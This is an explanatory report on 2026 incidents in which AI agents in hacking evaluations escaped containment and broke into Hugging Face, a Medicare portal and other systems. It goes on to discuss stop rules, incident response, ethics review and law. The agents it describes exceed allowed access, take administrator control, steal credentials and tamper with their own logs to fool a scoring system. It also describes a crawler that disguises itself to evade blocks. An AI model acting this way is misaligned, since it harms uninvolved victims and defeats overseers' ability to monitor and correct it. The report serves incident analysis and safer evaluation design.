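Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also had to reconstruct what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company advised its users to replace their access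 tokens as a precaution.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents in its own research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder had taken them. The companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the cause.

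The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's containment had failed. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

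Hugging Face was one of several victims. The agents used someone's account on an unnamed storage service to hold files, and broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. By 28 July OpenAI had counted four accounts on four other services that the agents had entered during the incident. They had only read from two of these. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the service owners as its review went on.

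Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But for the first nine days after the break-in, Hugging Face had to assume that a criminal might hold its credentials, while OpenAI had the transcripts that could have shown otherwise.

### Stop conditions

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents in separate runs were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders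 found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The people who saw each signal had to decide for themselves how serious it was, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the message board meant. Written stop conditions would have made that decision beforehand. For example:

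| What the team sees | What it halts |
|---|---|
| An agent acts on a system outside its scope | That run, and others with the same setup |
| An agent uses a password or key that nobody gave it | Every run that shares the environment |
| Runs that should be separate exchange messages | The whole evaluation |
| An outsider complains or reports damage | Every run that can reach that person |
| The monitor or the log stops working | Every run |

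The responders on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages, so the third condition would have halted the evaluation two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI did interrupt the evaluations in July but restarted them within days, so a halt in June would have helped only if the company had also found the cause. Before restarting a run, the team should therefore be able to explain how the agents got out of bounds and show that they can't do it again by the same or a similar route.

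Pausing a run at every alert need not ruin it, even if most alerts are false. If a monitor raises 20 alerts a week and the team pauses everything for half an hour each time, it loses ten hours out of 168, or about 6% of its running time. That loss is real, but small compared with the harm a missed alert can do to a stranger.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before the rule existed, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

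OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But as OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence about the next incident, which may involve another type.

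### Halting every run

AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of its alert in July. OpenAI took much longer, partly because the model was running in many places. After the alert on 19 July, it began stopping the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July it blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere in the company. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another version and shut that down too.

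Whoever is on duty needs an up-to-date list of where each model is running, a control that stops them all, and permission to use it without first persuading the researcher waiting for the results. The team can practise by halting harmless runs at unannounced times and measuring how long it takes. Some of this practice should happen on a weekend, since the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday and Sunday.

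Ending a run stops the agent from taking new actions, but it doesn't reverse old ones. A restaurant may still be holding a table booked for a fictitious customer, and a program the agent left on someone else's server may keep running.

### Logs that the agent can't change

To find everything an agent left behind, the team needs a record of everywhere it acted. The gateway's request log can provide this, especially if it also saves the replies. *Agent Meltdowns* audited agents' outbound connections. An evaluator could do the same after every run by comparing each destination with the permitted list and having a person account for any that aren't on it.

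The agent must not be able to edit this record. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request. They found that the agents had put a lot of effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The tampering was meant to get the test's scoring system to accept answers the agents had obtained by cheating. It could also have misled investigators who relied on those logs.

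A team that keeps no separate log of its agents' outside actions has to search full transcripts for misconduct. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for misconduct, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. A log of outside actions would be far smaller, but the team would still need to search the transcripts, because an agent can also misbehave on a site it has permission to visit.

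### Removing what the agent left

The team should save a copy of whatever it removes. OpenAI preserved the files that its agents had stored on the outside service, and those files led it to Hugging Face. Deleting them might have destroyed the best clue to who the victim was. When leftover files are public, the team can ask the service to hide them first, then copy and delete them.

What agents leave behind on the team's own machines matters too. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the company's systems and used it to regain administrator access.

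How the team removes something depends on who owns the place where the agent left it. The team can close accounts that the agent opened and ask a site to take down posts, as AISI did with GitHub. If the agent left a malicious file on a stranger's server, the team should tell the owner exactly where it is and offer to help before any clean-up. The team should not go back into the server to delete the file itself, because it has no more permission to be there than the agent had.

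Some effects are harder to reverse. ASD (2026), the Australian agency responsible for cybersecurity, described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The gym's staff might be able to restore the customer's place if somebody told them before the class.

### Deleting the data

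Copies of stolen data can turn up outside the agent's own folder, in transcripts, backups and notes that one agent left for another. At Hugging Face, agents also copied some private data into public datasets, where anyone could have downloaded it. The owner needs to know about that exposure even if the evaluator has since deleted every copy it holds.

Investigators may need the data for a while to establish what happened. The team can store it securely, limit access to a few named people and agree on a deletion date with the owner. Before deleting the data, the team should offer the owner a copy of the evidence, and afterwards it should confirm the deletion in writing. It should also keep the transcripts out of future training. If the run was itself part of training, the model may already have learned from what the agent read, and deleting the data won't undo that.

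### The Australian Medicare portal

On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN General Assembly that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The break-in had happened three months earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

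Early on 19 June, while researching medical spending, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

The agent was running internally, not working for a customer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) attributes its agents' unauthorized access to Australian government websites to "internal training and evaluation". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the Medicare portal breach occurred during training of an internal-only model. The run was probably not a capability evaluation, and its task had nothing to do with hacking. Stop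 conditions written only for hacking tests would not have covered it.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of old runs. It told Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, in an email sent at 2:42 am to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff saw the email the following afternoon during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

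OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

Once a team has good reason to think that its agent entered a real system, it should tell the victim and state what remains uncertain. There is some reason to wait, since a mistaken warning could take up the weekend of a small organization's only security specialist, and OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. But a victim can often establish the facts faster than the evaluator, because she has her own logs and knows what is on the server. She may also delete old logs on a schedule, so the evidence the evaluator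 hoped to collect can be lost during a long delay.

OpenAI's email did contain useful details. It explained in outline how the agent got in, listed what it had read and offered a briefing with evidence. However, an inbox for tips about possible flaws is a poor place to report a completed break-in. The team should also telephone the organization's security staff, contact the national cybersecurity agency if the victim is a public body, and keep trying until a person replies. A first notice can be very short:

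> An AI agent run by our company entered your statistics server without permission on 19 June. We have stopped it. It read the files listed below and created one new file at this location. We do not yet know whether it did anything else. You can reach our response team at this number at any hour.

Australia may set a deadline for such notices. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Officials will consider time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but the review created no new duty. Under a three-day limit starting when a company discovers a break-in, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by mid-August, earlier than it did. The agency would still have been unaware of the break-in for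 eight weeks, because OpenAI had not looked for it sooner.

### How long the victims waited

The incidents at Anthropic and AISI allow a rough comparison. All dates are in 2026.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's four break-ins | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act against the victim | 11 July | 19 June | January, in one case | 25 July |
| Detection | Week of 13 July by the victim; 19–20 July by OpenAI | By 12 August | July for three; by September for the fourth | 28 July |
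| Who detected it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI, searching old runs | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | AISI's security staff |
| Notice to victims | 20 July | 10 September | Unclear | By 4 August |
| Public report | 16 July by the victim; 21 July and 26 August by OpenAI | 23 September by the prime minister; 28 September by OpenAI | 30 July and September | 4 August |

Evaluators found the misconduct within days when an alert led them to it, but when they had to search old records, finding it took up to eight weeks in the Medicare case and at least six months for Anthropic's January break-in. AISI has since started monitoring its evaluations as they run, which should shorten the delay further.

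Outsiders noticed the problem first in two of the four columns. Hugging Face discovered its intruder days before OpenAI did, and the student Sinan Can Demir challenged the malicious code while AISI's agent could still argue with him. Complaints are therefore still useful as a second alarm. Evaluators can also act on complaints not addressed to them. When a company announces that unidentified AI agents have broken in, as Hugging Face did on 16 July, every developer running hacking tests could search its logs for that company's name the same day.

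### The public report

A public report helps other evaluators avoid the same mistake and lets outsiders check whether the repair was adequate. Three days after OpenAI named its models, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it about five weeks after its first announcement. Hugging Face had released its own account on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems.

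Forlini noted that OpenAI's report contained no code and none of the real messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. The report also left out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. An evaluator can have good reason to withhold working attack code, but publishing a prompt is much less risky. The prompt is also important evidence, because the agents at Anthropic and AISI had received incomplete or false instructions about where they could act. Without it, readers can't judge whether OpenAI's agents disregarded a clear boundary or never received one.

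OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which include the intrusion but not the warnings in May and June or the company's response. The review still added to OpenAI's first account, which said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Other companies that host benchmarks now have reason to protect their scoring code as well as their answers.

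Some incidents become public only because someone other than the operator reports them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and the company did not disclose it for weeks.

The Agent Incident Registry warns that the number of disclosed cases does not show how often incidents occur. OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations after an unusually expensive search, and a developer that never looked could truthfully report none. Each report should therefore give both the number of runs that could reach outside systems and the share of known incidents that its search method catches.

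## Who reviews the plan and who answers for the result

A public report lets outsiders judge a test after it has gone wrong, but someone could have reviewed the plan before the test began. A reviewer of AISI's July instructions, for example, might have asked what the agents could do with their internet access. Several bodies could review such plans, but most of them see a plan too late or can't block it.

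| Who reviews | When | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Before the study, and again if it hears of a problem | The study | Often decides that a network test isn't research on people |
| Conference committee | After the test | Publication | Any harm has already happened |
| Reviewer inside the organization | Before and during the test | The launch, or a run in progress | Works for the organization that wants the results |
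| Outside investigator | Usually after an incident | Nothing directly | Depends on the access it gets |

### Ethics boards and conference committees

In the US, a university ethics board can refuse to approve a study, and can later suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm, but only if it first decides that the study is research on human subjects. The boards that reviewed Encore and the flawed Linux patches decided that neither was. A board would probably decide the same about a study whose application says "the agent sends requests to public websites".

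Many researchers in Amin and colleagues' study felt that ethics boards often approved projects without fully understanding the implications. An evaluator can help by describing how the agent might affect people instead of describing protocols. A board would find it hard to exempt a project whose plan included the sentence "The agent may email a restaurant's staff under a name it invents." Amin and colleagues also mention a proposal for federated ethics boards, which would spread the responsibility across institutions, so a small university might get help from a network specialist elsewhere.

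The Common Rule doesn't generally apply to an AI company that tests its own model with its own money, so the company may never have to have an ethics board review its plan.

Conference committees know more about networks. In recent years, the ACM Internet Measurement Conference has asked authors to discuss the ethics of their work, though those who see no problem can say so in one standard sentence. For 2026, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, required an appendix in which authors identify everyone with a stake in the research, explain how they reduced the harms, and justify both doing the work and publishing it. Both conferences revise their rules regularly, so authors need to check the current call for papers.

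The USENIX format suits agents better because an author who has to list stakeholders may think of bystanders. Happe and colleagues would add a safety review of the agent's software. It would cover which actions the software blocks, which ones it can't prevent because the model is unpredictable, and what could happen if someone modified the software.

Even a strict committee sees the work only after the test, as happened with Encore. It also has no authority over a test that a company reports on its own website, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their 2026 incidents.

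### Review inside the organization

People inside an organization can stop a test faster than anyone outside it, including a university board. AISI's staff ended their runs on 28 July, quarantined the test environments and, later that day, disabled all users' access to the models, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

Internal reviewers tend to share the assumptions of the people they review. AISI treated open internet access as standard, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that the evaluation could continue. An AI company or government institute may have no outside board to question such judgements.

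The Common Rule requires each ethics board to include at least one member from outside the institution and one who isn't a scientist. An AI company could likewise ask an open-source maintainer or someone who handles abuse complaints at a hosting company to join its review. The reviewers could approve a set of tests with the same model, tools and targets instead of approving every run, and look again when any of these changes.

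The internal reviewer also needs the authority to refuse a launch, and shouldn't report to the person who is waiting for the results.

### METR and Anthropic

So far, outside investigators have mostly started work after the harm occurred. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face intrusion after OpenAI had stopped the agents. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the company's own four break-ins. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with METR. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend, so it would have ended by early November.

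On 23 November, METR's list of updates showed no findings from this investigation. That is only weak evidence that METR had published none, since the list also omits its August report on OpenAI.

METR did publish two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, but Anthropic did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing text. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning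 threshold.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six researchers would get company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and privileged legal advice, and METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

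In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR had. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* supports part of this argument. In it, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected which redactions it contested.

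Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since none of the published terms gives it the power to stop a run. The October terms do make it harder for Anthropic to suppress a finding. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is also serious, though METR's willingness to disagree with the company about the threshold is evidence against that charge. An evaluator can treat METR as a reviewer of its plans only if METR sees them before launch and the evaluator has promised to accept a refusal.

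METR tests agents too, so it also needs a reviewer. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### What the law forbids

Whoever reviews the plan should have a lawyer check it. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It also covers people who are allowed to use a computer but enter parts of it that are off limits to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. In 2022, a federal appeals court found in a dispute between hiQ and LinkedIn that collecting web pages open to everyone probably isn't access without authorization.

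An agent that reads a restaurant's public menu is probably acting legally in the US. If it finds the manager's password in a public file and logs in, it has entered a restricted system, even if it changes nothing.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorized. The intent doesn't have to concern any particular computer, so an evaluator who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find couldn't defend herself by saying she didn't know of the victim.

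Permission from the owner is the best protection. Many organizations publish a vulnerability disclosure policy with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy's rules. The rules often forbid reading customers' data, tricking staff or disrupting the service. A safe harbour covers only what its author controls, so a restaurant's promise may not bind the company that hosts its booking system.

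Researchers without permission have less protection. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. A capability evaluation may not qualify, because it is meant to measure the model, not to find flaws in the computer the agent enters. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. The UK's 1990 Act contained no equivalent defence. In December 2025 the government said it was looking at adding one, so a reviewer there should check whether the law has changed.

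The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, not computer break-ins. Happe and colleagues point out that it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. They say it is unclear how these exemptions apply in practice, for example if researchers release an agent as open source. The Act's testing exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that it covers a test on the live internet.

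### Intent when the agent chose the act

The main US and UK hacking offences both require a person to have intended the access. An evaluator who orders an agent to break into a stranger's server intends the break-in just as if she had typed the commands herself. She does not intend a break-in that happens because the agent escaped a carefully isolated test through an unknown flaw.

The difficult case is an evaluator who expects an incident but doesn't want one. If she planned 50 runs like AISI's, she would be almost certain that some agent would act against a stranger, without knowing which agent or stranger. A company that builds hundreds of bridges can be almost as certain that a worker will die on one of them, yet nobody would say it intended the death. A court might reason the same way about the evaluator, but courts have had little opportunity to decide such cases.

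Carelessness alone is usually not enough for these crimes. The US and the UK both have offences that cover reckless damage, but the US offence still requires intentional access, and the UK offence requires the person to know that the act was unauthorized. Deliberate ignorance is a greater legal risk for the evaluator. US courts can treat her as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, for example by switching off a monitor after its first alert.

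Her legal position also changes once she learns that an agent is inside a stranger's system. If she lets it keep running to see what it does, a prosecutor can argue that she intends the access from then on. Stopping the run immediately is therefore both right and legally safest.

A victim may also be able to sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent, but may struggle to prove what happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that in the 2026 incidents, the party that caused the harm held the main record of it.

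### Lawful tests that are wrong, and the reverse

An evaluator who sends volunteers 200 unchecked bug reports through a public form probably breaks no hacking law, but the volunteers lose many hours reading them. Similarly, it is wrong for an agent to ignore an opt-out in a website's robots.txt file, even if the website has no legal way to enforce it.

Research that site operators accept may still be illegal. A researcher who changes an ID number in a web address to check whether a clinic exposes its patients' records might commit an offence in the UK, yet most of the operators Hantke and colleagues surveyed were comfortable with academics running that kind of check.

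An evaluator can't use *The Menlo Report*'s exception for justified lawbreaking to excuse what an agent did on its own initiative, because nobody weighed the justification before the agent acted.

### Sharing responsibility for an agent

Even if nobody broke the law, someone should answer for the harm. The agent is a poor candidate. Philosophers traditionally hold someone responsible only if they acted freely and understood what they were doing. Happe and colleagues leave open whether an agent can meet these conditions and look instead at the people around it.

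The user, who gives the agent its task, remains responsible for what she could foresee, much as an employer may be for an employee's errand. She can't pass all of it to the tool-maker, who wrote the software that connects the model to its tools, or to the model-maker, who trained the model. Happe and colleagues assume here that neither hid anything malicious in their product. The model-maker may share the responsibility, especially if they were careless or deliberately trained the model to do harm.

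Happe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Luciano Floridi to explain how several parties can be responsible for one harm. Floridi argues that many actions, none of them wrong in itself, can together cause something seriously wrong. In such cases, he would hold everyone who contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to excuse them. Adding another contractor therefore doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility.

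Happe and colleagues think someone may have an excuse for causing a harm that nobody could have foreseen. They imagine a tool-maker who equips an agent with the best safeguards available. Later, a user replaces the model with a stronger one, which gets past the safeguards in a way no one could have anticipated. Blaming the tool-maker would mean judging her by knowledge she couldn't have had. She still helped cause the harm and may have duties that come with her role, but the case for blaming her is weaker.

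In Anthropic's July incidents, the contractor Irregular built the exercises, and Anthropic both developed and evaluated the model. Either company could have found the open connection with a simple test, so neither can be excused for missing it.

Irregular has a better excuse for not foreseeing the model's behaviour, because it could hardly predict how an unreleased model would reason after many hours. Anthropic knew more, since its reports on earlier models had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, including a model that searched a computer for users' credentials. It also ran the tests without the safeguards of its released products, which it says would have blocked the behaviour in all three incidents. In Anthropic's defence, it had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

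Floridi's default would hold too many parties responsible if it allowed no excuses. The free email service that Mythos 5 used to register with PyPI also contributed to the harm, but it had no reason to suspect a rogue agent. An evaluator has the most knowledge and control of anyone involved, because it chooses the model, the tools and when to launch.

The evaluator and its contractor should also agree in writing who tests the connection, who watches the runs and who notifies anyone harmed. Lowenstein Sandler advises organizations to check whether their contracts require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment. A restaurant that an agent attacks by mistake has no contract with anyone involved and can't find out who set which firewall rule. The evaluator should therefore answer to the restaurant for all the harm, then settle with its contractor and the model's developer.

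### A worked review

Suppose an AI company wants to know how often its agent can book a restaurant table for eight, which many booking systems make difficult. It plans 200 runs on the live web and hires a contractor to carry them out. A reviewer marks the first draft of the company's ethics statement.

| Question | First draft | Reviewer's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Why the live web? | "For realistic results." | Weak: what would a mock site miss? |
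| Who could it harm? | "Nobody. The study has no human subjects." | Weak: a false booking can cost a restaurant a table |
| Who has agreed? | "Restaurants with a booking form invite bookings." | Weak: they invite diners, not tests |
| What limits the agent? | "The prompt tells it to act responsibly. Each agent sends at most 30 requests a minute." | Weak: a prompt is not a barrier, and more agents mean more load |
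| How likely is an incident? | "Very unlikely. We had none in 40 trial runs." | Weak: 40 clean runs can't rule out a rate of 7% |
| Is it legal? | "Yes. The sites are public." | Weak: the agent may go beyond the public pages |
| What happens to the data? | "We encrypt transcripts and delete them after 90 days." | Good, but will you train on them? |
| Who can stop it? | "The research team checks the results every evening." | Weak: a day's harm could be done by then |
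| Who answers for harm? | "The contractor." | Weak: you chose the test and supplied the model |

The company can't fix these answers by rewording them, because most of the problems are in the plan. It redesigns the test and submits a new statement:

> We need the live web because the mock site where we tested form-filling can't show how real booking systems and staff respond to a party of eight. Restaurants could lose tables and staff time, and the agent might read or change other diners' bookings. If it got past our limits, it could harm people we can't list. The owners of 20 restaurants and the company that runs their booking system have given written permission for the actions described here, which our lawyer has checked, and we will treat anything else as unauthorized and stop. Each restaurant will receive ten test bookings, one per weekday, for tables that we pay for, and the owners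 have told their staff. Other diners have not agreed, so the booking company has given us test accounts that can't open their records. A gateway that the agent can't change allows only these 20 sites and labels our traffic, and all runs together can load at most 100 pages a day from each site. The agent has no email or telephone, and its prompt states these limits and lets it give up without penalty. We don't know how likely an incident is, but our 40 clean trial runs are compatible with a rate of 7%, which would mean about 14 incidents in 200 runs. We will therefore do one run at each restaurant first and review all 20 before continuing. We encrypt transcripts, delete them after 90 days and do not train models on them. A duty officer from outside the research team watches every run and can halt them all, and any restaurant can have them halted by calling her. A change of model or tools requires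 a new review. We answer for any harm. The contractor checks each morning that the gateway blocks other sites, and if an agent affects anyone outside the test, we will telephone them the same day.

The reviewer might still question the staff's consent, since a waiter whose employer has agreed to the test can't easily refuse. The owners could let staff pass test bookings to a colleague. The company also has to accept that its results may not apply to restaurants that would have said no, because those that volunteer may be more patient with an agent.

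## Whether agents working for users owe the same duties

The restaurants in the revised plan agreed to a test. A user who asks an agent to find her a table for eight on Friday writes no ethics statement, and no reviewer sees her request, but her agent could still overload a booking site or read another diner's details.

Research norms mostly protect people from what a program does to them, and a restaurant contacted by an agent needs that protection whether a researcher or a customer sent it. Researchers can justify a small risk to strangers by pointing to knowledge that will benefit others, but a user booking a table can point only to her own benefit. She therefore has less excuse than a researcher for having her agent do anything the restaurant wouldn't expect.

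### Consent to a real customer

A user also has to justify an agent's actions less often than an evaluator does, because implied consent covers many actions by a user's agent that it wouldn't cover in a test. A booking form, for example, is meant for people who intend to turn up, not for evaluators making fake bookings.

An agent booking a restaurant table for a user may do only what the restaurant would accept from the user herself. She may book one table, but she shouldn't hold tables at six restaurants and cancel five of them an hour before dinner. People could always do this, but few bothered because making six phone calls is tedious. An agent removes the tedium, so behaviour that restaurants tolerated because it was rare could become common.

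The user can't consent on behalf of people whose interests conflict with hers. For example, an AI assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class.

### The user's browser or an automated visitor

Some websites don't want agents to visit, even on behalf of a real customer. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, thinks the customer should decide. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) quotes the company's argument that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for users. On this view, an agent inherits its user's permissions, so it may go wherever the user may. Few people would say a blind reader needs a newspaper's permission to use software that reads its pages aloud. If websites could ban any program they disliked, they could control which tools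 people use to read the web.

Amazon thinks websites should decide whether to admit shopping agents. It compares the agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A site's owner pays for the servers and has to sort out mistaken orders, so she may have good reason to refuse automated visitors even if a person sent each one.

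Both companies also have commercial motives. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Perplexity's complaint that Amazon cares more about showing people advertisements than about making shopping easier. Perplexity wants people to shop through its browser.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, accused Perplexity of evading blocks. Some Cloudflare customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked its two declared crawlers, but complained that Perplexity could still read their pages.

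To check, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to prohibit all automated access. It then asked Perplexity questions about the sites and received detailed answers. Cloudflare found that when a site blocked the declared crawler, a second crawler visited, posing as Chrome on a Mac and switching between internet addresses. The declared crawler for users' questions sent 20 to 25 million requests a day, and the disguised one sent 3 to 6 million. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised crawler, Perplexity's answers became vaguer.

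Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and used its own system to attribute the disguised traffic, so the daily totals deserve some caution. The experiment with new domains is stronger evidence, because it is simple and Cloudflare also ran it on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's crawler stopped after reading robots.txt, and stopped again when Cloudflare removed the rule and showed it a block page instead.

Perplexity can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that Cloudflare's staff typed the questions themselves, so a person had asked for each answer, whereas robots.txt was designed for crawlers that collect pages without anyone asking. But this doesn't justify the disguise. An agent that a site blocks should tell its user, as a human assistant would tell her employer if a shop turned her away.

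### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns what an agent may do inside a customer's own account. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*).

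Amazon sued Perplexity that November, calling it an intruder that had used code instead of a lockpick (MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and said users have the right to choose their own assistant (ConsumerAffairs, *Battle of the robots*).

In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*).

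A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the court understood Comet:

1. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon, as any browser would.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
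4. The agent carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, and the court found this consistent with both sides' descriptions. The court concluded that the agent is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or a similar California law.

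The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The interpretation could affect internet measurement researchers too. The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had warned in a brief that it would discourage journalism and public-interest research (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

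The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The case involved an agent that runs in a browser on the user's own machine. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, uses a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so a court might decide that OpenAI, rather than the user, is accessing the site.

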